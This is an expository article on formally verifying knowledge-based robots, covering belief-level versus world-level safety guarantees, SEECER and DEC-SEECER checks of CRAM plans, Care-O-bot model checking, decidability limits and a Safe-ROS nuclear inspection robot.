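# Formal verification of safety in robots that act on explicit knowledge, and its limits for learned components

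## How knowledge-based robots are built and what a proof about them says

A knowledge-based robot chooses actions by consulting a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules written in symbols that a program can reason over. For example, the knowledge base might contain the fact that the charging dock is in room 3 and the rule that the robot stands still while a person is within reach. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program or machine has a precisely stated property in every case that a given description allows, whereas testing shows the property only in the cases tried. Explicit rules suit formal verification because another program can search through them and reason about them, which is much harder with the numerical weights of a neural network.

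Certification is one reason to want such proofs. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022), in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, report the position of a committee of the US National Research Council that tests alone are not sufficient evidence for software that must be highly dependable, and that developers also need analysis. But a proof is always about something written down, such as a program or a description of a building. Whether it holds for a physical robot depends on how the written symbols connect to the robot's sensors and wheels.

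### From a sensor reading to a movement

For example, a delivery robot might drive down a corridor at 1 metre per second and have to stop when an obstacle is too close. Its front laser scanner measures distances many times a second, and at one moment the shortest distance straight ahead is 0.79 metres. Rules about obstacles cannot use that number directly, so a small program finds that it is below the threshold of 0.8 metres and writes the symbol `obstacle_close` into the knowledge base.

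This step from sensor data to symbols is called grounding. *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* (Paulius and Sun, 2018) distinguishes high-level knowledge, which describes relations between things in a structured, symbolic way, from low-level data such as joint angles and points in space, which have neither structure nor symbols. Once `obstacle_close` is in the knowledge base, it is a belief, a statement the robot currently treats as true, whether or not it is. A plan matches the belief and issues the command `stop`. The motor controller then lowers the wheel speed, and the robot rolls a little further before it stops.

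A threshold is the simplest kind of grounding. To produce a symbol such as "person ahead", a robot usually needs a learned component (mostly a neural network), whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. Some designs use a separate module to translate data into symbols. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) built satellite software with an "abstraction engine" that converts continuous data, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into discrete statements, such as "a thruster is broken". The reasoning program works only with the discrete statements, so anyone checking it has a definite list of the symbols it can receive.

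A single robot command also depends on many lower-level components. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2024) describes the usual three-layer design, in which a controller layer runs motors and recognises objects, a middle layer assembles simple tasks such as driving to a place, and a top layer decides what to do. The top layer treats "grasp the object" as a single step that always works if its preconditions hold, which is often false on real robots. One of Hofmann's examples is a logistics robot whose depth camera takes time to start and can disturb the light barrier of the machine the robot serves. The robot has to switch the camera on well before it grasps and keep it off when it is not needed. A planner cannot arrange this if its model represents grasping only as a single action. Hofmann adds that formal guarantees about such details,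 for example that the camera is off while the robot moves, are impossible unless the model includes the low-level system.

### Four kinds of architecture

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents derive from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the world, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it is pursuing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a filtering step that turns desires into intentions by checking which are achievable given the beliefs. In practice, a programmer writes a library of plans. Each plan in Gwendolen, the language that Dennis and colleagues use, has the form `trigger : guard ← body`. The stopping rule would be roughly `+obstacle_close : { B moving } ← stop`, which means that when the belief `obstacle_close` arrives and the robot believes it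 is moving, it stops.

Soar is a production-rule system, so its knowledge about how to act is a set of if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of a working memory. *Score* (2023) lists the five phases of Soar's cycle as input, elaboration, decision, application and output. For the delivery robot, an elaboration rule would keep `obstacle_close` in working memory for as long as the distance stayed under the threshold, and another rule would propose the operator "stop". Once Soar had selected that operator, further rules would place the command in the buffer that leads to the motors. Soar can select only one operator at a time. If the rules propose none, or several without grounds to choose between them, Soar reaches what Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, calls an impasse, and opens a sub-problem to resolve it. A proof that the robot stops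 in time has to account for what the wheels do while Soar works on that sub-problem.

Plan-based systems start from a vague task and fill in the details as they go. *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon, 2023) describes one such system for kitchen work. Given a request like "fetch the milk", CRAM works out the missing parameters (where to stand, which grasp to use) by querying the plan itself, the perception system and a knowledge base, KnowRob 2.0. KnowRob constructs many of its logical statements on demand from current sensor data and motion-planning algorithms. The knowledge base is therefore partly a set of computations, and a verifier could not read through it as a fixed list. CRAM's designers also treat failed actions as normal. With hand-written heuristics choosing the parameters, the robot repositions its base 3.6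 times on average when it takes a milk box out of the fridge.

Golog is a programming language built on the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. In this logic, S₀ is the initial situation, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, and Poss(a, s) states that a is possible in s (*Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, 2022). Programs combine actions and tests by sequence, choice and repetition. Choices can be left open, so one program can end in several different situations. An interpreter uses the logical description to work out which steps are possible. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* mentions a Golog mail-delivery program that ran on two different robot platforms.

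### Methods of proof

A safety property is a precise statement that something bad never happens, for example that the robot never touches a person while moving. Verifiers write this as □¬bad, where the operator □ ("always") means "at all future moments". The operator ◇ ("eventually") means "at some future moment", so ◇at_dock states that the robot will reach its dock. A specification needs both kinds of statement because a robot that never moves satisfies □¬bad but never does its task.

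Model checking automatically searches every possible execution of a model or program for one that violates a property. For the delivery robot, the checker would try every order in which `obstacle_close` can appear and disappear while a plan is running, and report any order that leaves the wheels turning. Most checkers work on a simplified model. Java Pathfinder, a tool for Java programs, explores the executions of the program itself, which is slower but avoids the risk that the model differs from the code. Dennis and colleagues use a version of Java Pathfinder adapted for BDI programs.

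In theorem proving, a person or a program derives the property from axioms by logical rules while a computer checks each step. For example, one can prove that the delivery robot's stopping distance from any speed v is at most v²/(2a), where a is the braking deceleration. This single proof covers infinitely many speeds. According to Dennis and colleagues, such proofs generally take a long time and need highly skilled users.

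Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs. If the threshold test is given an unknown distance d rather than 0.79 or 0.81, the run splits into one path for d < 0.8 and another for d ≥ 0.8, which together cover all numerical readings. Symbolic execution may also reveal a path that nobody anticipated, such as the one for a scanner that returns no number.

All of these methods need an environment model, a description of the world that the verifier checks the robot's program against. A very simple one would be "at most one obstacle, and it never moves". The assumptions of a detailed model can end up in code, where the people who rely on the result cannot see them. Dennis and colleagues therefore choose an over-approximation, a model that permits everything the real world can do and more. In the corridor, their model lets `obstacle_close` switch on and off at random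 at every step. If the program behaves properly in this model, it behaves properly under any actual pattern of obstacles.

With an over-approximation, the checker may report violations that could never occur physically. The number of cases also grows quickly, because ten independent yes-or-no perceptions already give 1,024 combinations at each step. An over-approximation covers only combinations of the perceptions that somebody thought to list, and Sridharan stresses in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* that robots often work where nobody knows the space of possible scenarios in advance.

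Assume-guarantee reasoning reduces the number of cases to check. The verifier proves something about each component on stated assumptions about the others, then combines the results by logic. Dennis and colleagues do this for two rescue robots, a searcher and a lifter. They check separately that the searcher sends a message whenever it believes it has found a human, and that the lifter comes to believe the human is free whenever it receives such a message. They explicitly assume that messages arrive, and conclude that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free.

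### Belief-level and world-level guarantees

That last conclusion is about a belief of the lifting robot, and the person under the rubble would like something stronger. Dennis and colleagues, who argue that the decision-making program should answer for its choices and not for everything that happens afterwards, write the two kinds of statement side by side:

- □¬bad: always, nothing bad happens.
- □B¬bad: always, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening.

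A proof of the upper line, under stated assumptions about sensors, motors and surroundings, is a world-level guarantee. A proof of the lower line is a belief-level guarantee, which establishes what the robot does given its beliefs. Suppose "bad" means that the delivery robot runs into an obstacle, and a model checker has established that the program always stops the robot when the robot holds the belief `obstacle_close`. If the brakes work, there are four cases.

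| | Robot believes `obstacle_close` | Robot does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Obstacle present** | It stops. Both statements hold. | It drives into the obstacle. □B¬bad holds and □¬bad fails. |
| **Obstacle absent** | It stops for nothing. Both statements hold. | It drives on. Both statements hold. |

The belief-level statement does not cover the top right cell. The program makes no error there, since it has the same beliefs and takes the same action as in the cell below, where the corridor is empty. Checking the program against its own beliefs cannot distinguish the two cells, because they differ only in the state of the corridor.

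Closing the gap requires added premises about the world. Dennis and colleagues show how to do this with a robot that searches for one human on a three-by-three grid. Model checking showed that if the robot never believes it sees the human, it will eventually have believed itself to be in each square. They add three assumptions to this result about beliefs. The robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square; it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there; and the human does not move.

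Suppose the robot never believed it saw the human. The model-checking result implies that it would at some point believe it was in the human's square. The assumption about movement implies that it would really be there, and the assumption about sensors implies that it would then believe it saw the human, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot does at some point believe it sees the human, and since its sensors are correct, the human is really in the same square. The proof fails if the human can move, because the robot and the human might never be in the same square at the same time.

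"Exactly when" places two requirements on the delivery robot's sensor. Safety requires that the robot believe there is an obstacle whenever there is one (no misses). The other requirement, that there be an obstacle whenever the robot believes there is one (no false alarms), matters only for getting the parcels delivered. An engineer can often reduce misses by raising the threshold and accepting more false alarms, up to the point where the robot hardly moves.

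### What the knowledge base leaves out

The right-hand column of the table covers both robots that have looked and found nothing and robots that have not looked. Which case a missing fact represents depends on how the program reads its knowledge base. On the closed-world reading, the program assumes that a simple fact is false if it cannot show the fact to be true. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule and notes that ordinary relational databases follow it. For example, a passenger who is not on the list has no seat. On the open-world reading, a fact that is not stated is unknown.

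The closed-world reading is harmless for the timetable of a delivery round, but it can be fatal for "no person here". Suppose the camera has crashed, so no facts about persons arrive. A plan with the guard "not believed: person here" will go ahead, because the closed-world reading treats a missing fact as false. A plan with the guard "believed: area clear" will wait, because it requires a report from a component that has checked the area. This more cautious guard slows the robot down, and someone must build a component that can positively establish that an area is clear and decide how many seconds its reports stay valid.

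The two readings can mix within a single line of code. The searching robot concludes that the area is empty if it believes each square on its map to be empty. This rule treats individual squares cautiously, since an unvisited square does not count as empty. But it applies the closed-world reading to the list of squares, so if the map failed to load, the robot would have no squares to check and would immediately conclude that the area was empty.

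The choice also affects what □B¬bad means. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens. For a robot with gaps in its knowledge, this is a weaker claim than always believing that nothing bad happens, because a robot with no beliefs at all satisfies it. The two claims are equivalent under the closed-world reading. Some agent languages distinguish them by letting a programmer store the negation of a belief as a separate belief, as the agent definition in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) does. In such a language, "person", "no person" and no entry are three different states.

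### Assumptions behind a world-level guarantee

For the delivery robot, the step from "stops whenever it believes `obstacle_close`" to "never hits an obstacle" takes at least one assumption at every layer:

1. Sensor reading: the scanner returns a distance for every obstacle in the robot's path, within a known error and a known delay. A glass door, or a table top above the height of the laser beam, breaks this.
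2. Grounding: whenever an obstacle is within 0.8 metres, the symbol `obstacle_close` appears within a fixed time. With a threshold test one can prove this from the code and the sensor's error bound. With a learned component there is usually only an error rate measured on past data.
3. Belief: the symbol stays in the knowledge base until the obstacle has gone, no other rule deletes it, and a missing symbol means that the robot has looked.
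4. Rule or plan: the program issues `stop` whenever it holds the belief. Model checking can prove this part, provided that the interpreter on the robot runs the program in the same way as the checker did.
5. Motor command: the command reaches the controller in time, and no other part of the software overrides it.
6. Movement: the brakes achieve the deceleration in the model, on this floor and with this load. If sensing and reasoning take 0.2 seconds and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it rolls 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, which fits within 0.8 metres.
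7. Surroundings: obstacles keep still, or move no faster than the model allows. A person who walks towards the same robot at 1.5 metres per second meets it about a third of a second after the scanner first registers 0.8 metres, while it is still moving at three quarters of its original speed.

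## Household robots: checking plans against a symbolic model of the world

When a robot carries groceries from a shelf to a table, most of the possible failures concern the state of the world, such as two bottles in the same place or an object left behind. A guarantee about the robot's beliefs does not cover these. In his University of Bremen dissertation, *Modelling, Verification and Test of High-Level Robotic Plans*, Meywerk (2023) observes that most earlier work checked only internal properties of a robot's plan, and argues that judging a robot's behaviour requires considering its effects on the environment. He therefore checks plans for CRAM, the kitchen-robot system introduced above, against a symbolic model of the robot's surroundings.

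Programmers write CRAM plans in the CRAM Plan Language (CPL), an extension of Common Lisp. CPL is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation, and Meywerk does not restrict it to make verification easier.

### Running a plan on unknowns

Meywerk's tool SEECER works on plans compiled into bytecode, a flat list of simple instructions, which is easier to execute symbolically than nested Lisp expressions.

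Every physical action in CPL goes through one function, `perform`, which normally sets off motion planning, perception and motor control. SEECER replaces it with a mock, a stand-in that looks the same to the plan but only updates a model of the world. When the plan orders a step forward, for instance, the mock tests whether the robot faces a wall. If it does, the mock switches on a "bump" signal, and otherwise it changes the robot's coordinates by one. The check then runs as follows:

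1. The engineer leaves open whatever may vary, such as the column x of a pit, and adds assumptions such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 2. Assertions in the code state what must hold at that point, for example that the robot is not in the pit.
2. SEECER executes the bytecode one instruction at a time and keeps a path condition, which collects everything that must be true of the unknowns for the program to have got this far.
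3. When a test depends on unknowns, SEECER uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula of logic and arithmetic true. If both outcomes are possible, the run splits, and SEECER adds the test to one path condition and the negated test to the other.
4. At an assertion c, the solver searches for values that satisfy both the path condition and ¬c. Any such values describe a concrete world in which the plan breaks the rule. If there are none, the assertion holds in every world that leads down this path.
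5. SEECER follows each path to its end before it takes up another. If it runs out of paths without finding a violation, the plan is correct for this model and these assumptions.

Meywerk first tried this on the Wumpus World, a textbook puzzle in which an agent searches a grid of rooms for gold. The agent dies if it enters the room with a monster, the Wumpus, or any room with a pit. It smells a stench next to the Wumpus, feels a breeze next to a pit, and has one arrow. Meywerk left the positions of the Wumpus, the gold and the pits unknown, so one check covers every layout of a given size.

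He wrote two plans and kept an earlier, faulty version of each. One fault is in the function that decides whether the neighbouring rooms are safe. After smelling a stench, the agent shoots and smells again, and the rooms count as safe if the stench has not persisted. The faulty version lacks the `not`, so the agent treats the rooms as safe when the Wumpus is still alive. SEECER found a fatal layout for each faulty plan in less than a second on every grid.

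Proving the corrected plans safe took much longer, because SEECER then had to finish every path. The Slalom plan, which leaves the dungeon as soon as it feels a breeze, took at most 16 minutes to verify, on a 10 by 10 grid with five pits. The Column-wise plan keeps exploring after a warning, so it branches far more often. Verifying it with five pits took 1 minute on a 4 by 4 grid, 21 minutes on 5 by 5, and 3 hours 49 minutes (10,357 paths) on 6 by 6. On grids of 7 by 7 and larger, verification exceeded the eight-hour limit. With no pits, SEECER checked the same plan on a 10 by 10 grid in 4 minutes, so the size of the world mattered less than the number of different things the agent might perceive in it.

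### An environment written in logic

The mock for the Wumpus World assumes that the agent feels a breeze exactly when an adjacent square contains a pit. A reader would have to find this assumption in the program code, and the engineer would have to write a new mock for every new environment. Meywerk's extended tool, DEC-SEECER, instead reads a description of the environment, written as a list of logical sentences in the Discrete Event Calculus.

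The event calculus describes the world through fluents, which are statements that can change over time, such as "room 1 is dirty", and through events, which here are the robot's actions. The situation calculus behind Golog has a branching tree of possible histories, whereas the event calculus has a single line of times 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its main expressions are:

- HoldsAt(f, t): fluent f is true at time t.
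- Happens(a, t): action a takes place at time t.
- Initiates(a, f, t) and Terminates(a, f, t): if a happens at t, then f is true, or false, at t + 1.
- Releases(a, f, t): if a happens at t, then f may take either value from t + 1 on.

Two general principles shorten the description an engineer has to write. By the law of inertia, a fluent keeps its value unless an action changes or releases it, so the engineer doesn't have to state that driving to room 2 doesn't move the dirt in room 1. Circumscription is the rule that nothing happens except what the description lists. Without it, a solver could wrongly refute a cleaning plan by inserting an action that the robot never ordered.

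If there are finitely many rooms, objects and times, then "for every room" only abbreviates one statement about room 1, another about room 2, and so on. The whole description becomes a long formula over yes-or-no variables, which a solver can handle. Each time the plan calls `perform`, DEC-SEECER adds a Happens statement to this formula, and it reads the action's answer from a fluent named ReturnVal. It then checks whether the following can be true:

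path condition ∧ description of the world ∧ U

Here U stands for "some safety property fails". A solution is a counterexample, complete with the state of the world at every time.

### Two rooms and a dirt detector

Meywerk illustrates the method with a vacuum cleaner in two adjacent rooms, each of which may be dirty or clean. It can go left, go right, clean the room it is in, and detect dirt there. Going left in the left-hand room has no effect, and likewise on the right. The plan is to go left, detect, clean if the answer is "true", go right, detect, and again clean if the answer is "true". It should satisfy two properties:

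- P1: at the end, no room is dirty.
- P2: the robot never cleans a room that is already clean.

The model includes the axiom that, after Detect, ReturnVal is true if the robot's room is dirty and false otherwise. With this axiom, P1 and P2 can be proved by hand. After going left, the robot is in room 1 wherever it started. It cleans the room if the detector returns "true"; otherwise the room is already clean. No action makes a clean room dirty, so by inertia room 1 stays clean to the end. The same reasoning applies to room 2, so P1 holds. P2 holds because the robot cleans a room only after the detector returns "true", which by the axiom means the room is dirty. DEC-SEECER gives the same result, since none of its formulas for this plan has a solution.

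Now suppose that the detector can be wrong. It is not enough to delete the axiom, because inertia would then hold ReturnVal at its initial value and both detections would give the same answer. One also has to add Releases(Detect, ReturnVal, t), which leaves each answer free. The proof then fails in two ways:

| Time | Missed dirt (room 1 dirty, room 2 clean) | False detection (both rooms clean) |
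|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robot goes left | Robot goes left |
| 1 | Detector returns "false", wrongly | Detector returns "true", wrongly |
| 2 | Robot goes right | Robot cleans a clean room: P2 fails |
| 3 | Detector returns "false", correctly | Robot goes right |
| 4 | End: room 1 is still dirty, P1 fails | Detector returns "false", correctly |
| 5 | | End: both rooms are clean, P1 holds |

Eight possible starting states (two robot positions and four patterns of dirt) and four combinations of answers give 32 possible runs. Both properties hold only in the eight runs where both answers are right.

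Each property depends on only half of the axiom, because P1 fails only if the detector misses dirt and P2 fails only if it gives a false alarm. Meywerk also checks a fixed sequence that uses no detector: go left, clean, go right, clean. This sequence satisfies P1 from every starting state without any assumption about sensing, but it violates P2 whenever a room starts clean. So if leftover dirt were the dangerous outcome, the engineer could omit the sensor. This is rarely possible when the hazard is a collision with a person, because a robot that treated every place as occupied would never move.

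### The supermarket plans

For a more realistic test, Meywerk used Shopping, a demonstration plan from CRAM's official repository in which a human-sized robot with two arms moves objects from a supermarket shelf to a table. The shelf is wider than the robot's reach, so the robot has to choose where to stand for each object. If it stands right in front of the shelf, parts of the shelf can block its view, so it must first look from further away.

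The model of this shop consists of 56 logical sentences. It divides the shelf into three rows of four sections, divides the table into sections, and gives the robot a few places to stand. The safety properties require that the robot never reach an internal error state, that every action have its intended effect, and that no two objects ever occupy the same position. Another property requires all objects to be on the table at the end. A longer plan, Shelf Filling, puts objects from anywhere in the shop into their proper rows. Meywerk planted errors in two copies of each plan.

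| Plan | Planted error | Result | Paths | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | none | safe | 16 | 2,144 |
| Shopping 2 | reversed comparison, so wrong standing position for some objects | violation | 2 | 343 |
| Shopping 3 | robot looks for objects from wherever it starts | violation | 1 | 176 |
| Shelf Filling | none | safe | 123 | 31,370 |
| Shelf Filling 2 | robot forgets objects it had postponed | violation | 10 | 2,823 |
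| Shelf Filling 3 | robot overlooks some occupied places | violation | 11 | 3,326 |

DEC-SEECER found every planted error and proved both original plans safe, taking 36 minutes for Shopping and almost nine hours for Shelf Filling. It spent between 86 and 98 per cent of that time converting the event calculus into Boolean formulas. Meywerk points out that faster conversion methods exist, so the run times largely reflect the tool's conversion step rather than the difficulty of the problem.

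The proofs cover all initial placements of the objects and all starting positions of the robot, its arms and its torso that the model can express. They cover two objects for Shopping and three for Shelf Filling. If two objects do not fill the table, the check would miss a fault that appears only when the table is full. The positions are also coarse. The model counts two bottles in the same section as a collision, but not two bottles that touch across the line between sections. The modelled supermarket has no people in it, and Meywerk names humans and other robots as a subject for future work.

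The solver works on a close translation of the robot's plan, because SEECER executes bytecode compiled from the CPL plan and nobody has to rewrite the plan in another language. *Towards Formal Verification of Plans for Cognition-enabled Autonomous Robotic Agents* (2019), the group's first publication on the subject, used an intermediate language for plans, environments and beliefs. One still has to trust that SEECER interprets the bytecode as the robot's own software does.

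The larger risk is a mistake in the mock or the 56 sentences, which replace everything below the level of the plan. To find mistakes in such models, Meywerk built another tool that searches for runs in which the logical model and CRAM's simulator give different results. This helps, but the simulator is also idealised. It moves the robot to its target instantly, so an obstacle on the way does not necessarily stop it, and Meywerk had to add checks for that. Even when the model and the simulator give the same result, both may contain the same mistake about the real shop.

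### Symbolic fault injection

Real robots often fail to grasp objects. In CPL, a low-level module reports this by "throwing" a failure of a certain type, and a handler further up in the plan can catch it and try something else. If no handler matches, the plan usually crashes and the robot stops in the middle of its task. Engineers normally look for unhandled failures by running simulations, which tend to miss rare combinations of failures.

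Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system reacts. The symbolic version covers all combinations of failures at once. SEECER replaces each basic action with an unknown integer. For grasping, 1 means the gripper did not reach its goal, 2 means it closed completely and so holds nothing, and any other value means no failure. Subroutines that reason about the situation, for example to choose a parameter, may return any value of the right type unless the engineer limits the range. SEECER then lists every failure that can reach the top of the plan without a suitable handler catching it.

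Meywerk applied this to eight general plans for fetching and delivering objects, built from 17 basic actions with 13 types of failure, and found gaps in all eight. Some gaps were missing handlers, which a programmer might have noticed by reading the code. Others appeared only when an action inside a failure handler also failed. The most complex plan, Transporting, had 59,161 paths and took 568 seconds to analyze. The analysis is this fast because SEECER caches states and, when two paths reach the same state, continues only one of them. Without caching, the analysis of Transporting did not finish within an hour.

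However, this method does not detect a wrong answer that raises no failure signal. For example, a robot's camera might mistake a bottle of cleaning fluid for the milk it was sent to fetch. The gripper closes around something solid and no module throws a failure, so the fault-injection analysis cannot distinguish this run from a correct one. The analysis does include wrong answers from reasoning subroutines, since these may return anything, but SEECER reports such an answer only if it later causes an unhandled failure. Because the analysis contains no model of the kitchen, it cannot identify cleaning fluid on the breakfast table as an error.

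Verification can miss even a failure that is signaled. In one of Meywerk's examples, a handler responds to a failed grasp by printing a warning and then continues the plan. The method counts this failure as handled. Because the handler changes no variables, SEECER treats the states after a failed and a successful grasp as identical, and caching merges them, although the robot holds the object only after the successful grasp. Finding such errors would require combining free answers, as in the example with the faulty dirt detector, with an event-calculus property about where the objects are. Meywerk's experiments do not combine the two methods.

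### Care-O-bot: from database rules to a model checker

Questions about translation become more pressing when people rewrite a robot's program in another language before checking it. Care-O-bot is a commercial robot assistant with one arm and a tray. The University of Hertfordshire keeps one in its Robot House, a suburban home with more than 50 sensors. A database of 31 default rules determines what the robot does. For example, when the tray is raised and empty, one rule makes the robot turn its light yellow, lower the tray, turn the light white, and record that the tray is down.

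Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, rewrote the rules by hand in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together. A translation program then turned the Brahms model into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker. The model also contained the house, a clock, and a person who could do one of five things, or nothing, at any point in an afternoon. SPIN confirmed four properties in 20 to 31 seconds each, using 10 gigabytes of memory or more. In symbols, one of them is:

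□( B_robot(B_person go_to_kitchen) ⇒ ◇ B_robot(location = kitchen) )

Whenever the robot believes that the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it will eventually believe that it is in the kitchen. In their English version of this property, Webster and colleagues write that the robot will eventually move there, which is a statement about the world. In a longer article, *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016), Webster, Dixon and colleagues connect belief to the world by assuming "complete sensor accuracy", which they define as every agent believing whatever is true. The claim about the kitchen needs the converse, that what the robot believes about its location is true. This follows if the assumption also applies to negated statements and the robot never believes both a statement and its negation.

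The choice of properties also limits the result. One property is that at 5 p.m. the robot will eventually believe the medicine is due, but the underlying requirement is that it remind the person to take it. All four properties require something to happen eventually, and none rules out harm, such as the robot lowering its tray onto a hand.

The hand translation was mostly straightforward, with one Brahms construct for each rule, because Brahms rules have the same if-then form. Rules that involve a dialogue needed several constructs, and here the model can leave out behaviour that is possible in reality. When the robot asks whether the person would like to watch television together, a tablet offers three answers. In the 2016 article's example, the simulated person always chooses television, so SPIN does not examine what follows from the other two. An over-approximation would include all three.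 The automatic translator handles only a subset of Brahms. It is based on a formal definition of the language, but Webster and colleagues use it as a finished tool and do not prove that its output behaves like its input.

The tray rule shows that a faithful translation of a program can still omit an important case. In the original rule, the robot records the tray as lowered after giving the command. The Brahms version does the same and represents the movement as an activity that takes some time and always succeeds. Neither version covers a tray that jams.

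Webster and colleagues put more work into modelling the environment. They recorded one resident of the house for about four and a half days in a log of 569 entries. An exact replay of the log exceeded one of SPIN's size limits, so they could check only the first 21 hours. The replay is a single run, so checking it proves little about other days. They suggest using it to test the model by comparing the model's predictions with what the real robot did in the same hours.

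They then let the simulated person choose freely among 26 activities, most of them from the log. This was still unrealistic because people do several things at once, so the next version combined overlapping activities, such as sitting in the dining area, having a meal and taking medicine, into 133 combinations. The number of states rose from 302,160 in the original model to more than 4 million, and the time to check most properties rose from about 10 seconds to more than 14 minutes. All four properties held in every version. But the 133 combinations are only those that one person showed in less than a week, and someone with other habits could soon do something the model does not cover.

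### Soar agents in Uppaal

Researchers have also tried to verify agents written in Soar, the production-rule system described earlier, although the main example is a pilot and not a household robot. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, describes an agent that works through aircraft checklists. The agent uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to find a path through a checklist, then generates new Soar rules from that path. The researchers translate these rules for Uppaal, a model checker for real-time systems, and verify them before the agent uses them in operation. The properties require that the agent begin within a certain number of steps, check every item, and finish within a given range of steps. *Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent* presents the same approach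 for agents that work with humans on a mission.

This translation has more gaps than the one for Care-O-bot, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues list several. One is that Soar fills in some values at run time. For example, in the rule "if some item is unchecked, propose checking it", Soar replaces "some item" with whatever its working memory contains at that moment. A Uppaal model has a fixed set of variables, so the translator has to list the possible items in advance or reproduce Soar's matching process. Pointers are a related difficulty, since objects in Soar's working memory refer to one another. The researchers also note the need for a "pre-operator", presumably a way to refer to a variable's value one step earlier.

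Because the properties count steps, a step in Uppaal must correspond to a step in Soar. The translation must also reproduce how Soar chooses between proposed operators and what it does at an impasse. If it carries over only the rules, the model checker checks an agent that behaves differently from the real one. Research on this continues, and Soar's publication list includes *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala and colleagues, 2025).

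### Why the set of objects has to be limited

Meywerk's supermarket contains two or three objects, and the Robot House has a fixed list of rooms and activities. The models are restricted in this way partly for speed and partly because of a theoretical limit. First-order knowledge consists of facts and rules about "every" or "some" object, with no fixed list of the objects that exist. Verification of programs that act on such knowledge is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give a correct answer in finite time for every program and every property.

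No algorithm can determine, for every program a tidying robot might run, whether the robot will ever enter the kitchen. Suppose the robot has two piles of cups and an unlimited supply of further cups, and can add a cup to a pile, remove one, and test whether a pile is empty. The heights of the piles then act as two counters, and a simple program with two unlimited counters can carry out any computation. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a robot ever enters the kitchen could therefore also determine whether any given computer program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Even without any program, no general procedure can determine whether a statement follows from a set of first-order rules.

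The simplest remedy is a finite domain. With three objects and twelve places on the shelf, "object i is in place j" amounts to 36 yes-or-no facts, and a solver can in principle go through all their combinations. The Discrete Event Calculus uses a finite domain and also makes the number of times finite. Questions about the environment alone then always have an answer. This guarantee does not extend to questions about the plan, because CPL is Turing-complete. Meywerk concedes that his tool may never finish on a plan that does not terminate, and that he could rule this out only by severely restricting the plans.

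Claßen, Lakemeyer, Zarrieß and colleagues keep the domain unlimited and instead combine three restrictions that make verification decidable for Golog programs, including those that run forever. They allow only two variables in each formula, limit the effects of actions (for example to the objects that the action names), and limit how a program may choose the objects it acts on. They also showed that dropping any of these restrictions makes verification undecidable again. The restrictions are noticeable in practice. For example, two variables are enough to state that every cup is on some shelf, but not that if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c.

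De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi studied bounded theories in the situation calculus, where infinitely many objects may exist but at most a fixed number of facts hold about them at any moment. A delivery robot that handles an endless stream of parcels but knows about no more than four at a time would meet this condition. Verification is decidable because parcels the robot knows nothing about are interchangeable. The checker only has to track which of the current parcels are the same and what holds of each, and there are finitely many such patterns. One can also check whether a given theory stays within its bound.

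These results matter for CRAM because its knowledge base normally gains objects during use. Beetz, Mösenlechner and Tenorth, who introduced the system, count it as an advantage that nobody has to state the whole domain in the knowledge base beforehand, but a check with a finite domain requires this. If DEC-SEECER has proved Shopping safe for two objects and the robot discovers a third on the shelf, the proof no longer applies. The engineer could repeat the check with three objects, but the robot would have to wait, and for Shelf Filling a check with three objects took almost nine hours.

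It is more practical to allow for new objects in advance. The model could contain ten slots for objects, each in use or empty, and the robot could refuse an eleventh object or forget one it no longer needs. Bounded theories justify this in general, provided that the robot does forget. If it keeps a permanent record of every cup it has seen, it will eventually exceed any bound. Forgetting is risky because, on a closed-world reading, a forgotten object does not exist, so the robot may try to put something else where it is.

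All of this concerns new objects of a known kind. The existing axioms apply to another bottle because it behaves like the bottles in the model. If the robot encounters a lit candle for the first time, somebody has to write new rules about what a flame does to nearby objects, and a proof made under the old rules does not cover the new ones.

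## A nuclear inspection robot: verifying decisions made from beliefs

Checking a robot's whole plan, as Meywerk did, can take hours. It takes less work to verify only a small program that can stop the robot and leave most of its other software unverified. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) took this approach with a four-wheeled robot meant to inspect rooms containing radioactive material so that people do not have to enter them. According to *Nuclear Inspection Case Study* (Taylor and Benjumea), UK regulation requires a safety claim supported by argument and evidence for any operation at a nuclear site, and existing methods of assuring autonomous robots are not robust enough to meet this requirement.

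The robot's ordinary software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named channels. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures distances to surrounding surfaces. Several nodes use the scans to locate the robot on a stored map, and a node called `move_base` plans a path and sends velocity commands to the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues do not verify any of this software, and they expect sensor noise or a wrong position estimate to sometimes make `move_base` steer the robot somewhere unsafe.

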